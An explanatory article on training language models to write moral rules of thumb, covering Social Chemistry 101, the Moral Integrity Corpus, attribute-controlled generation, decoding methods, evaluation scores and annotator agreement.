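# Training language models to generate rules of thumb that explain moral judgments

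## What is a moral rule of thumb, and what would make it an explanation?

A moral rule of thumb is a one-sentence judgment of a kind of action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". People use these rules to teach children manners, defend their own decisions and criticise other people's. Since 2020, researchers in natural language processing have collected large numbers of them and trained language models to write new ones for unfamiliar cases. They often present a generated rule as an explanation of a moral judgment, meaning that it shows why an act seems wrong or fine.

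*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the format along with a corpus of 292,000 rules. For example, it lists four rules for the case "Punching a friend who stole from me". Each rule consists of an action and a judgment of that action.

| Rule | Action | Judgment | Whose conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is unacceptable to injure a person. | injuring a person | unacceptable | the narrator's |
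| People should not steal from others. | stealing from others | should not | the friend's |
| It is bad to betray a friend. | betraying a friend | bad | the friend's |
| It is OK to want to take revenge. | wanting to take revenge | OK | the narrator's |

The situation is the case being judged. In this example it is a single phrase, but it can also be a question with a chatbot's reply, or a short story. The word "punching" appears in the situation but in none of the four rules. The rule about injury puts the punch into a wider class of acts, and the rule about betrayal does the same for the theft. Connecting the particular act to a class of acts is most of what a rule of thumb contributes.

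A verdict is a judgment on a particular case, such as that this punch was wrong or that it was acceptable. The table contains no verdict, and the four rules together do not imply one. Someone could accept all four and still think the punch excusable, because none of them determines how much the theft counts against the injury. The rules favor different verdicts, but they do not contradict each other, since the last one permits wanting revenge without taking it.

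In other cases, the rules openly conflict. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of rules about chatbot replies, gives the example of a chatbot that is asked about illegal marijuana and answers that it smokes to relax. One rule for this reply is "It is bad to use harmful substances", which the reply breaks, and another is "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which it follows. So anyone who asks a model for "the" rule behind a case is asking it for one of several.

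### What counts as a rule

Forbes and colleagues asked crowd workers, hired online, to write rules that explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgment and an action. If the situation is telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" meets this requirement, but "Boats are expensive" does not. A rule also had to make sense to a reader who had never seen the situation.

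The hardest requirement to meet was the right level of generality. For "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", the guidelines reject "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" as too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague. They accept "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". The accepted rule can take the opposite side from the two rejected ones because the guidelines regulate the form of a rule and leave its content to the writer.

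Ziems and colleagues kept the format and gave their annotators an exercise in which a villain forces someone to kill one parent to save the other, and a chatbot replies that it would laugh. "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death" is an acceptable rule of thumb. "It is wrong to be insensitive" is too vague, and "It is wrong to laugh like that" depends on context the reader lacks.

Some rules in this format are not moral. Social Chemistry also includes advice about taking prescribed medicine and remarks such as "It is nice to be tall". *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a corpus of short narratives built on Social Chemistry's rules, uses only those about morality and social norms, and leaves out the controversial and value-neutral ones. It calls a rule a "norm" and defines it as a rule of conduct that most people generally observe. This definition is stricter than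 Social Chemistry's, which allows a rule to express a belief that hardly anyone shares.

### Describing judgments and prescribing conduct

All three corpora belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right and wrong. Prescriptive (or normative) ethics tries to establish what is right and wrong. A survey could refute the descriptive claim "Many Americans think it rude not to tip a waiter", but not the prescriptive claim "You ought to tip waiters".

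The annotation schemes reflect this aim. Forbes and colleagues had workers estimate what share of people would agree with each rule. When workers labelled how good or bad an action was, they recorded the judgment already in the rule, not their own. Ziems and colleagues also collected estimates of worldwide agreement, and write that they do not treat the rules as universally binding. They contrast their work with Delphi, a model that other researchers trained on several moral corpora to judge described acts directly. They cite critics who objected that Delphi gave a single AI's prescriptions global authority.

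The corpora describe the judgments of a narrow group of people. Social Chemistry covers the norms of English-speaking North America, and notes that people elsewhere would judge a kiss on the cheek as a greeting very differently. Ziems and colleagues recruited only workers in the United States, a quarter of whom leaned conservative.

The descriptive reading also fits a corpus better than a model's output. In the corpus, "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death" appears with an estimate of how many people would agree. When a model outputs the same sentence without that estimate, the sentence is an unattributed moral assertion. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against taking their models' rules as moral advice.

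### Moral foundations

The rules in two of the corpora are sorted by the kind of concern behind them, using moral foundations theory. This theory in social psychology, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham, traces moral judgment to a small number of basic concerns that different people and groups weigh differently. It first had five foundations, and its proponents later added liberty. Forbes and colleagues used the original five, and Ziems and colleagues used six. Ziems and colleagues found no single authoritative definition of any foundation in the psychological literature, so they wrote working definitions for their annotators, which are paraphrased here with some of their example rules.

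| Foundation | Concern | Example rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | safety, health and happiness of others | You shouldn't abuse your kids. |
| Fairness | equal or equitable treatment | Parents should not have a favorite child. |
| Liberty | freedom to make one's own decisions | It is bad to stop people from voting. |
| Loyalty | unity, and promises to one's own group | You shouldn't flake on your friends. |
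| Authority | social roles, duties, privacy and order | You should respect your teachers. |
| Sanctity | purity, cleanness and innocence | You shouldn't make inappropriate jokes. |

A rule can belong to several foundations or to none. In the punching case, the rule about injury fits most naturally under care and the rule about betrayal under loyalty. But readers can infer little from a rule's foundation about whether the rule will support or count against a reply. In the marijuana case, Ziems and colleagues connect possible harm with both the rule against harmful substances and a rule that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. The first rule counts against the chatbot's reply, and the second supports it.

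### How a language model writes a rule

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program selects one word, adds it to the input and computes new probabilities for the word after it, and so on until it selects a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole rule r for a situation s is the product of these steps:

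p(r | s) = p(first word | s) × p(second word | s, first word) × …

The model's next-word probabilities depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Developers first set them by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples of one task. For this task, an example might pair "Punching a friend who stole from me" with "It is unacceptable to injure a person". If the model gives "injure" a probability of 0.1 in that position, the error for that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the probability rises to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7.

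The training error depends only on the probability the model assigns to the annotator's words, not on whether the rule is a good reason. A fine-tuned generator therefore in effect estimates what an annotator would write. Where annotators wrote four different rules for one case, training spreads the probability over all four.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user describes the task in the input, and the model continues the text. In few-shot prompting, the input also includes a few examples, in this case situations paired with rules of thumb. Jurafsky and Martin note that such examples seem to convey the task and the output format more than the right answers, and that even examples with wrong answers can help. A prompted model can therefore pick up the form of a rule of thumb from a few examples, while the moral content comes mostly from its earlier training.

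Both kinds of model need a method for choosing words from the probabilities. This step, called decoding, affects which rule the model generates.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next word at each step, so it always continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", and it always produces the same rule for a given situation. Because it never revises an earlier choice, it can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose a rule could begin with "It's" (probability 0.5) or "You" (0.4), and the most probable next word has a probability of 0.3 after "It's" and 0.6 after "You". Greedy decoding picks "It's", which leads to a two-word opening with probability 0.15, although starting with "You" would have given 0.24. Beam search avoids the mistake in this example by keeping several promising openings at once, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes it, so it can find a sentence that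 is more probable overall.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after observing that beam search made long texts repetitive, while drawing from all possible words produced gibberish. Their method keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then draws one at random. With p at 0.9, the example above keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and drops "that". Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives "all" a chance of about 48 percent.

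Holtzman and colleagues focused on open-ended writing and considered repetition a smaller problem where the input tightly limits the output, as in translation. Writing a ten-word rule for a given situation is closer to translation than to writing a story. Even so, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories used nucleus sampling, and Ziems and colleagues tried all three methods. With nucleus sampling, the same model can produce the rule about injury on one run and the rule about theft on the next, so a single printed rule is weak evidence of what the model would usually write.

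Researchers often score the output automatically against a reference rule, usually one that an annotator wrote for the same case. BLEU measures how many of the generated text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE also measures overlap in words or word sequences, but emphasizes how much of the reference the generated text recovers. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings in context, so a synonym can count as a match. All three measure similarity to the reference, so a good rule about theft can score poorly if the reference is about injury.

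### Four questions about a generated rule

The word "explain" means something different in the work on each of the three corpora. Forbes and colleagues wanted rules that explain social norms to a newcomer. For Ziems and colleagues, a rule can explain why a reply may strike someone as acceptable or problematic. Emelin and colleagues had models generate a norm to explain the difference between a moral and an immoral action. A rule could do any of these things without explaining how a model reached a verdict, so it helps to ask several questions about it separately.

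One test of an explanation is whether the rule fits the case. "It's rude to point at people you don't know" is a sound rule, but it is irrelevant to judging a punch. People can judge fit without agreeing with the rule. Ziems and colleagues told their raters to assume that a rule was true and then judge how well it applied.

To explain a judgment, a rule of thumb should be specific enough. "It is wrong to be unkind" fits the punch, but it fits thousands of other acts equally well, so a reader learns almost nothing about the punch from it.

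To explain a moral judgment, a rule of thumb has to give a reason for it. "It is wrong to punch a friend who stole from you" explains almost nothing about the verdict "wrong", even though it fits the case perfectly and is very specific, because it only repeats the verdict as a rule. "It is unacceptable to injure a person" is better, since it names a feature of the punch that would also count against a kick or a shove, but it is only part of a reason because it leaves out why the theft didn't excuse the punch. A later section develops a test for distinguishing reasons from restatements.

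A rule of thumb may not be the model's own reason for its verdict. The rules in the corpora come from people, and a generator trained on them can write a fitting, specific and well-reasoned rule for a verdict that came about in some other way. Emelin and colleagues found that a model trained to classify actions as moral or immoral relied partly on individual words that happened to be more common in one of the two classes. Such a model might answer "wrong" because of the word "punching", and a generator could then supply a rule about injury. Testing whether the rule had anything to do with the verdict would require changing the case and checking whether the verdict changes, for instance by replacing the punch with a harmless act, or by keeping the injury but describing it in milder words.

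## How does a model learn to write rules with chosen attributes?

A generator trained only on situations and rules gives its user no control over which rule it writes. For the punch in the previous section, it could write a rule about injury, theft, betrayal or revenge. Forbes and colleagues wanted users to be able to request a certain kind of rule, such as one about loyalty or one that nearly everyone would accept. They labelled the rules in Social Chemistry 101 with attributes and put the labels into the training text as if they were words.

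### Where the situations and rules came from

The corpus has 104,000 situations from four sources. *From Physical to Social Commonsense* (Forbes, 2021), the dissertation that reprints the study, gives examples from each source.

| Source | Situations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions | 32,000 | I'm scared of being a dad |
| r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly | 30,000 | banning my ex from my Spotify account |
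| ROCStories, a corpus of short everyday stories | 30,000 | Her husband surprised her on her birthday with plane tickets! |
| Dear Abby, an advice column | 12,000 | Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House |

Three of the four sources mostly describe trouble between people, and from the fourth, ROCStories, the researchers kept only sentences likely to mention two people. The corpus is therefore weighted heavily towards conflicts between partners, relatives and friends. Readers of r/AmItheAsshole vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues did not use these votes in the corpus.

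Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for a situation. They produced 292,000 rules, nearly three per situation, averaging ten words each. About 260,000 of the rules are distinct.

Workers had to balance vagueness against specificity, as in the tipping example, but even the people who set the boundary evidently found it hard to draw. Forbes and colleagues say a rule against being selfish generalizes well, but their detailed guidelines reject the very similar "It's rude to be cheap". A model trained on the corpus therefore learns from rules on both sides of the boundary.

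Workers also had to express a separate idea in each rule for a case, so trivial inversions were banned. A worker who had written "It's rude to wake people up" could not add "It's polite to let people sleep", because the second rule only flips the action and the judgment. This helps with attribute control, since labels can only steer a model between rules that differ in substance.

### What the labels record

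After a rule was written, a worker made what Forbes and colleagues call a breakdown by copying out the action that the rule judges, rewording it where necessary, and labelling both the rule and the action. The corpus contains 365,000 breakdowns, more than one per rule on average, because several workers labelled some of the rules. Each breakdown covers 12 attributes. The table lists the ones tested in the experiments below, and the rest mainly record which person in the situation the rule is about.

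| Attribute | Describes | Possible values | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | rule | morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Shaking hands after losing a game: social norm |
| Moral foundations | rule | any of five, or none | Copying answers in an exam: fairness |
| Expected agreement | rule, and separately the judgment of the action | five steps from "almost no one" to "universal" | It's okay to try again when you fail: common belief |
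| Agency | action | something a person does, or something that happens to them | Being stuck in an earthquake: experience |
| Social judgment | action | five steps from very bad to very good | Driving a friend to the airport: good |
| Legality | action | illegal, tolerated, legal | Using a cellphone while driving: tolerated |
| Cultural pressure | action | five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Reading before bed: discretionary |
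| Taking action | action | five steps from explicitly not happening to explicitly happening | For "Not tipping the bartender at the club", going to the club: explicit |

A generator cannot simply infer the social judgment label from the cultural pressure label, or the reverse, even though the two sound alike. Forbes found many actions that workers considered good or bad but felt no pressure about, and others that they considered morally neutral but still felt pressure to do or avoid.

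A model gets far more training examples for some attribute values than for others. Of roughly 285,000 labelled rules, 128,000 involve care and only 20,000 involve sanctity. Workers called the action illegal in about 5,000 cases, tolerated in 12,000, and legal in the vast majority.

These labels came from 137 crowd workers. They first took a paid test on the guidelines, and the researchers then reviewed all of their early rules by hand. Forbes and colleagues report that 89 percent of the workers identified as white and 7 percent as Black, 55 percent were women, and two thirds were in their twenties or thirties. Ninety-four percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

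To see whether background affected the labels, the researchers had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people from Democratic-leaning states expected more people to agree with a given rule than other workers did. The effects were small, with standardized coefficients between 0.05 and 0.07, and gender made no detectable difference to the labels for social judgment or cultural pressure. The public corpus leaves out the workers' demographics, which had to be requested from its creators for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), a paper that reuses the 400 rules. A user who asks a generator for a "universal" rule is asking for one that this group of workers expected nearly everyone to accept.

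### Splitting the problem into two models

Write s for the situation, r for the rule, a for the action and b for the attributes. Forbes and colleagues started from the probability of everything a worker wrote, given the situation: p(r, a, b | s). They divided the attributes into b_r, which describes the rule, and b_a, which describes the action. The chain rule of probability then gives two factors:

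p(r, a, b | s) = p(r, b_r | s) × p(a, b_a | s, r, b_r)

The first factor is the probability of a rule together with its attributes. The second is the probability of the action and its attributes given the rule. The second is easy to model because the action nearly copies part of the rule. For example, the worker extracts "caring for the elderly" from "It's good to care for the elderly".

Forbes and colleagues therefore dropped the rule from the second factor and trained a separate model on p(a, b_a | s). This model is given only the situation and has to produce an action worth judging. As a result, the product of the two models no longer equals the joint probability in the equation, and a rule and an action generated separately for the same situation may not belong together.

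The researchers call the resulting models the Neural Norm Transformer, after the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They fine-tuned several existing networks in the same way: GPT and GPT-2, which continue a text, and BART and T5, which take an input text and produce a separate output text.

### Turning attributes into tokens

Every value of every attribute becomes a new token in the model's vocabulary, so there is one token for "bad" as a social judgment and another for "morality/ethics" as a category. Inside a model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A newly added token has no useful embedding yet. Forbes and colleagues gave each one the embedding of the corresponding word and averaged the embeddings where a value has more than one word:

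v(morality/ethics) = [v(morality) + v(ethics)] / 2

The token for "bad" therefore starts with what the model already represents about the word "bad", and training adjusts it from there. Other new tokens mark where the attributes, the rule and the action begin.

The researchers then arranged each labelled rule in five ways, each of which defines a task.

| Task | Input | Output | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
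| Text-only generation | situation | rule | p(r \| s) |
| Attribute prediction | situation | attributes | p(b_r \| s) |
| Controlled generation | situation and attributes | rule | p(r \| s, b_r) |
| Attribute labelling | situation and rule | attributes | p(b_r \| s, r) |
| Model choice | situation | attributes and rule | p(r, b_r \| s) |

They shuffled all five versions together and trained one rule model on the mixture in a single pass, so the same model can write a rule, label an existing one, or do both. They trained the action model the same way, with actions in place of rules.

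The two most important tasks here are controlled generation and model choice. In controlled generation, the user chooses the attributes, while in model choice the model first generates attributes that are probable for the situation and then a rule to match them. Lecture slides by Forbes and colleagues show the same field order for both tasks: situation, attributes, rule. GPT and GPT-2 train to predict every token, including the input, so the two tasks are almost the same for them during training. The tasks differ mainly in use, when either the user or the model fills in the attributes. BART and T5 train to predict only the output, so controlled generation does not train them to predict the attributes.

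### One training string

Forbes illustrates controlled generation with the blender example. In the version below, words in capitals stand for marker tokens, and each attribute value is a single token. A complete string would also include the rule's other attributes.

SITUATION Running the blender at 5am ATTRIBUTES fairness/cheating, controversial RULE You have the right to prepare food when you need to.

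Suppose a user keeps everything up to the rule but replaces "controversial" with "common belief". If the model follows the new label, the result might look like this invented example:

SITUATION Running the blender at 5am ATTRIBUTES fairness/cheating, common belief RULE It's unfair to wake your roommates when they need sleep.

Both rules concern fairness, but the first defends the person with the blender and the second criticizes them. One token can change the rule this much because the probability of every word depends on the attributes as well as the situation.

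The model learns to use the token because the corpus has several answers for the same case. For the situation "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", workers wrote one rule that it's bad to tell other people whom to spend time with, and another that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. If the action model had to predict one of these two actions and ignored the social judgment, the best it could do would be to give each a probability of 0.5, giving an error of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever one is right. If it uses the label "bad" or "okay" to tell them apart, the error can fall towards zero, so training favors using the label.

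However, an attribute token only shifts the probabilities of different rules without blocking any, so a user can request "common belief" and still get a controversial rule. How often the output matches the request has to be measured.

### How well the models followed instructions

Forbes and colleagues set aside a tenth of the situations for testing and generated text with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9. When they specified attributes, they used a combination that a worker had assigned for the same situation, so that every request was possible to fulfil.

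People rated the output's relevance from 1 to 3 and its adherence to each attribute. The adherence scores are micro-F1 values, which pool all the label decisions and run from 0 to 1. If every item has exactly one requested label and one observed label, micro-F1 is the share that match. The table gives the results with imposed attributes. Its last two columns come from the action models, because social judgment and cultural pressure describe actions.

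| Model | Relevance of rules | Category | Moral foundations | Expected agreement with rule | Social judgment (actions) | Cultural pressure (actions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 2.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.65 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BART | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT | 2.21 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
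| GPT-2 Small | 2.10 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL without pretraining | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

T5 wrote the most relevant rules. Forbes and colleagues describe GPT-2 XL as more consistent at following attributes, since it had the top score on five of the nine attributes. But four of those five describe actions rather than rules. Among the attributes that describe rules, GPT-2 XL beat T5 only on category, and T5 scored slightly higher on moral foundations and expected agreement. The raters' scores therefore give little reason to prefer GPT-2 XL for writing rules of thumb.

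The researchers also trained a classifier to assign attributes to generated text, and it scored GPT-2 XL's adherence on rules at 0.53 and T5's at 0.34. They regard the automatic results as confirming the human ones. GPT-2 XL scores higher in both, but the classifier's gap on rules is many times larger than the raters', so the size of GPT-2 XL's advantage depends heavily on whether people or the classifier assign the labels.

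The scores are also modest in absolute terms. A social judgment score of 0.51 means that roughly half of GPT-2 XL's actions carried the requested judgment on the five-step scale. The model scored lowest, at 0.28, on whether the action was taking place in the situation. Its 0.74 for legality is no better than the score of a rule drawn at random from the corpus, because nearly all the actions are legal. Some of the shortfall may come from the raters rather than the models, since two people can easily disagree about whether a belief is "common" or "universal".

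GPT-2 XL followed imposed attributes only slightly less well than ones it chose itself. Its average adherence on the three rule attributes was 0.63 when they were imposed and 0.67 when it chose them. A model can miss even its own labels, for instance by generating the token for loyalty and then a rule that raters classify as care. Imposing the attributes also raised relevance from 2.53 to 2.65. A plausible reason is that the imposed labels came from a person who had read the situation, so they contained some information about which rule would fit it.

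### What pretraining contributed

To find out how much the models depended on pretraining, the researchers replaced GPT-2 XL's pretrained weights with random ones and trained it on the corpus alone. With imposed attributes, the relevance of its rules fell from 2.65 to 1.35, close to the bottom of the scale. Adherence to category hardly changed, and adherence to moral foundations did not change at all. So hundreds of thousands of examples were enough to teach a network what a rule about care tends to look like, but not which rule applies to running a blender at 5am. That takes knowledge of noise, sleep and shared homes that the corpus mostly leaves unstated.

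Removing pretraining lowered scores more for labels that require more understanding of the action. The score for social judgment fell from 0.51 to 0.36, and the score for cultural pressure fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Model size also mattered, since GPT-2 Small was pretrained but reached a relevance of only 2.10.

Leaving out fine-tuning harmed the form of the output even more. GPT-2 XL with pretraining alone scored 0.46 out of 100 on BLEU, compared with 6.53 after fine-tuning. Its output did not resemble rules of thumb, so the researchers did not have people rate it. People found the rules from the model without pretraining largely irrelevant, but that model still scored 4.39, not far below the full model, because BLEU mostly reflected the phrasing that rules of thumb share.

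Weak rules can also score high on relevance. In the lecture slides, Forbes and colleagues show three generated rules next to human ones, with grades from the lecturer.

| Situation | Human rule | Generated rule | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying off my husband's loans without asking | You should help out your partner financially. | It's expected that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances. | A |
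| I decided to throw all my bait into the water. | It's bad to be wasteful. | It's ok to take part in a game of chance. | A |
| Tattooing my boyfriend while he was sleeping | You should never put a permanent mark on someone without their consent. | It's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other. | C+ |

The generated rule about finances arguably improves on the human one because it keeps the words "without asking". The lecturer praised the second rule as a nice abstraction, which seems generous, because fishing involves luck but throwing in all the bait isn't much of a gamble. The third rule got a low grade for being too generic. It applies to the tattoo, so a rater who scored only relevance could give it full marks, but it leaves out consent and permanence, which make the case unusual.

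### Rules for 50,000 news headlines

As a demonstration, Forbes and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to generate rules with attributes for 50,000 political headlines from 2018. They compared the attributes with ratings of each news source from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which uses five-point scales for political leaning and factual reliability. In the table, a positive number in the middle column means an attribute was more common for right-leaning sources, and a dash means they found no statistically significant association.

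| Generated attribute | Association with right-leaning sources | Association with reliable sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morality/ethics | −0.069 | −0.022 |
| Social norm | 0.019 | −0.006 |
| Advice | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Care | −0.033 | −0.016 |
| Fairness | −0.050 | – |
| Loyalty | 0.026 | −0.007 |
| Authority | – | – |
| Sanctity | 0.014 | −0.017 |

Headlines from left-leaning sources led to more rules about care and fairness, while headlines from right-leaning sources led to more rules about loyalty and sanctity. Forbes and colleagues write that this strongly corroborates earlier research by Graham, Haidt and Nosek on the moral language of liberals and conservatives. Headlines from more reliable sources led to somewhat more advice and fewer moral rules.

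"Strongly" overstates the result. The largest correlation, −0.069, accounts for less than half a percent of the variation (0.069² ≈ 0.005). For fairness, the share is a quarter of a percent. With 50,000 headlines, chance typically produces correlations of only about 0.004, so even the 0.014 for sanctity is statistically significant. The tests establish a direction for most attributes, but the effects are too small for a reader to infer anything about an individual headline or outlet. Authority, which moral foundations theory groups with loyalty and sanctity, shows no association.

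The method may partly explain the small numbers. Errors in the generated labels would weaken any real association, and the model was trained on personal anecdotes but applied to political news. The labels also describe rules that GPT-2 XL wrote, and those rules may reflect a headline's topic as much as its publisher's moral outlook. Outlets that cover different subjects would get different rules even if they made the same moral judgments about each subject.

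### Control without attribute tokens

Attribute tokens require someone to label a large corpus before training, and users can then choose only from the values used in those labels. Since models became able to follow written instructions, researchers have mostly controlled their output in other ways, though usually to generate text other than rules of thumb.

The simplest method is to describe the attribute in the prompt. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) generated new test cases for each moral foundation with prompts that define the foundation, rule out neighbouring concepts and list everyday settings to cover. One test case for emotional harm describes a teenager laughing loudly at a person fumbling with groceries on the sidewalk. A written definition can draw finer distinctions than a single token for care, but human experts still reviewed every generated item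 to check that it matched the intended attribute.

A prompt can also give the model the verdict. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026), some of the prompts state the moral judgment of a chatbot's reply and the foundations behind it, then ask the model to explain why they apply. This resembles controlled generation, except that the model writes an explanation instead of a rule. Because the model is given the conclusion, it has to justify the label whether or not the label is right.

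In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) used Social Chemistry's labels to select training data. They kept rules labelled with fairness and an agreement above 75 percent, and sampled 2,894 of them for training. GPT-5 mini expanded the situations from about 11 words to about 250 and wrote an opposite, norm-breaking version of each rule. The researchers then fine-tuned three current models, including Qwen-3.5-9B, on either the original rules or the opposite ones, and gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret that a user is keeping from a partner.

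Models trained on the norm-breaking version justified their choices by self-interest, while the original models appealed to safety. The difference may not come from the norms alone, since the norm-breaking scenarios were also 2.3 times as long and had a much larger vocabulary. This kind of control requires a separate round of training for each version, whereas a user of the Neural Norm Transformer can change a token between requests. Nguyen and colleagues could also override the trained behaviour with an instruction in the prompt.

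Other researchers change the numbers a model computes internally while it generates text. *Where Paths Split* (2026) does this at selected layers. It lets a user set two weights that add up to 1, one for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and one for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Unlike tokens for "good" and "very good", these weights allow intermediate settings. A scorer then estimates the mixture of the two theories in the text, and a weight of 0.7 should produce text that scores about 0.7 for that theory.

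*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares this type of internal edit with a persona prompt. It measures the effect of both by the model's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but a shift in those answers may not carry over to the rules the model writes for a particular case.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the closest successor to Social Chemistry's generator, a model that writes cultural norms. Its input is an ordinary prompt with a scenario and any available cultural context, and its training data cover 124 countries and regions. The prompt can ask for the single most relevant norm or for up to three. The training also takes a different approach to whether an action is happening, the attribute on which GPT-2 XL scored lowest. For each of 340 norms, Zhang and colleagues created one scenario in which nobody has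 acted yet, one in which someone follows the norm and one in which someone violates it. The generator has to recover the same norm from all three, so it learns to separate what people did from what the norm expects.

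## How does a model state the rule behind a line of dialogue?

Social Chemistry's situations already describe conduct, so its generator only has to identify the class of acts that a punch or an unpaid tip belongs to. In a conversation, a reader may have to combine two lines to see the conduct. Ziems and colleagues give an example in which someone asks a chatbot about its latest romantic interest, and it answers that it discovered how much it loves its sister. The question and answer are each ordinary on their own, and a rule against incest applies only when a reader connects them.

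### From Reddit questions to rules

The questions in the Moral Integrity Corpus come from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. Starting from nearly five million posts, Ziems and colleagues used word lists to select 217,700 questions on moral and subjective topics. They put each question to two chatbots, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, and to GPT-Neo, a general language model that they prompted to continue a conversation between two named people. This produced 653,100 replies. They then filtered for clear, relevant replies with some moral content, which left about 93,500, more than half of them from GPT-Neo. Annotators annotated a random 38,000 of these.

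The classifiers used in the last round of filtering were mediocre, with F1 scores between 56 and 72 out of 100, so some replies with little moral content got through. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot says that horror films start with a family moving house because most of them are based on a true story. The annotator's rule is "It is unhelpful to make up facts", which is reasonable but has little to do with the conversation's topic.

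For each question and reply, three annotators from a pool of 186 each wrote one rule. The rules for a reply therefore come from different people, whereas in Social Chemistry a single worker could write several rules for a case, and differences between them might only reflect the range of rules one person could think of. The annotators produced 114,000 annotations with 99,000 distinct rules. They could search Social Chemistry for examples as they wrote, which probably made the phrasing of the two corpora more similar.

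Each annotator then labelled whether the reply agrees with their own rule, disagrees with it or does neither (alignment). They estimated the share of people worldwide who accept the rule (consensus), in five steps from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, and rated how bad it is to break the rule (severity), from "fine" to "worst". They also chose any moral foundations that applied and wrote a revised reply that was neutral or followed the rule.

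### Two rules broken and two followed

The marijuana example from the first section, in which the chatbot also says that smoking helps its anxiety, shows what alignment adds. Ziems and colleagues list four rules for this example, one more than their procedure produced for each reply.

| Rule | The reply | Foundations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is bad to use harmful substances. | breaks it | care |
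| It's okay to try recreational drugs. | follows it | liberty |
| Breaking the law is wrong. | breaks it | authority |
| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works. | follows it | care, liberty |

The rule about the law depends on the word "illegally", which occurs only in the question, and the rule about medical treatment depends on the remark about anxiety, which occurs only in the reply. A model that saw only one of the two lines would have no basis for one of these rules.

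A rule and its alignment label together show whether the rule counts for or against the reply. With the label "disagree", the rule "Breaking the law is wrong" counts against the reply, though the rule alone does not show what its writer thought of the reply. The four labels do not settle the overall verdict, because two rules count for the reply and two count against it. Severity could help to weigh the rules if annotators agreed on how severe a violation is.

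### How far annotators agreed

To test this, Ziems and colleagues collected labels for each rule from three new annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The table also shows how common each foundation is. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a rule can have more than one foundation.

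| Label | Share of rules | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | – | 0.27 |
| Consensus | – | 0.10 |
| Severity | – | 0.12 |
| Care | 51% | 0.34 |
| Fairness | 21% | 0.28 |
| Liberty | 19% | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 19% | 0.46 |
| Authority | 18% | 0.27 |
| Sanctity | 11% | 0.20 |

These values are low, and agreement on consensus and severity is close to chance. Ziems and colleagues expected this for the two five-point scales, since one person's "bad" may be another's "horrible". They also report intraclass correlations between 0.42 and 0.72, which they call fair to moderate, but these describe the average of several annotators' labels. For care, averaging three annotators turns an alpha of 0.34 into 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) ≈ 0.61, which matches the correlation in the paper. Each rule's labels in the corpus come from one person, its writer, so alpha is the better guide to how far to trust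 them.

Ziems and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the writers' labels. The better one, ALBERT, reached a correlation of 0.59 with the writers on severity, while other people reached only 0.30. It also beat people on consensus and on all six foundations. A classifier trained on some 90,000 examples can learn how this group of workers tends to use the scale, which a new annotator can't know, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that ALBERT judges severity better than people do. People did better only on alignment, which depends more on reading the conversation correctly and less on how someone uses a scale.

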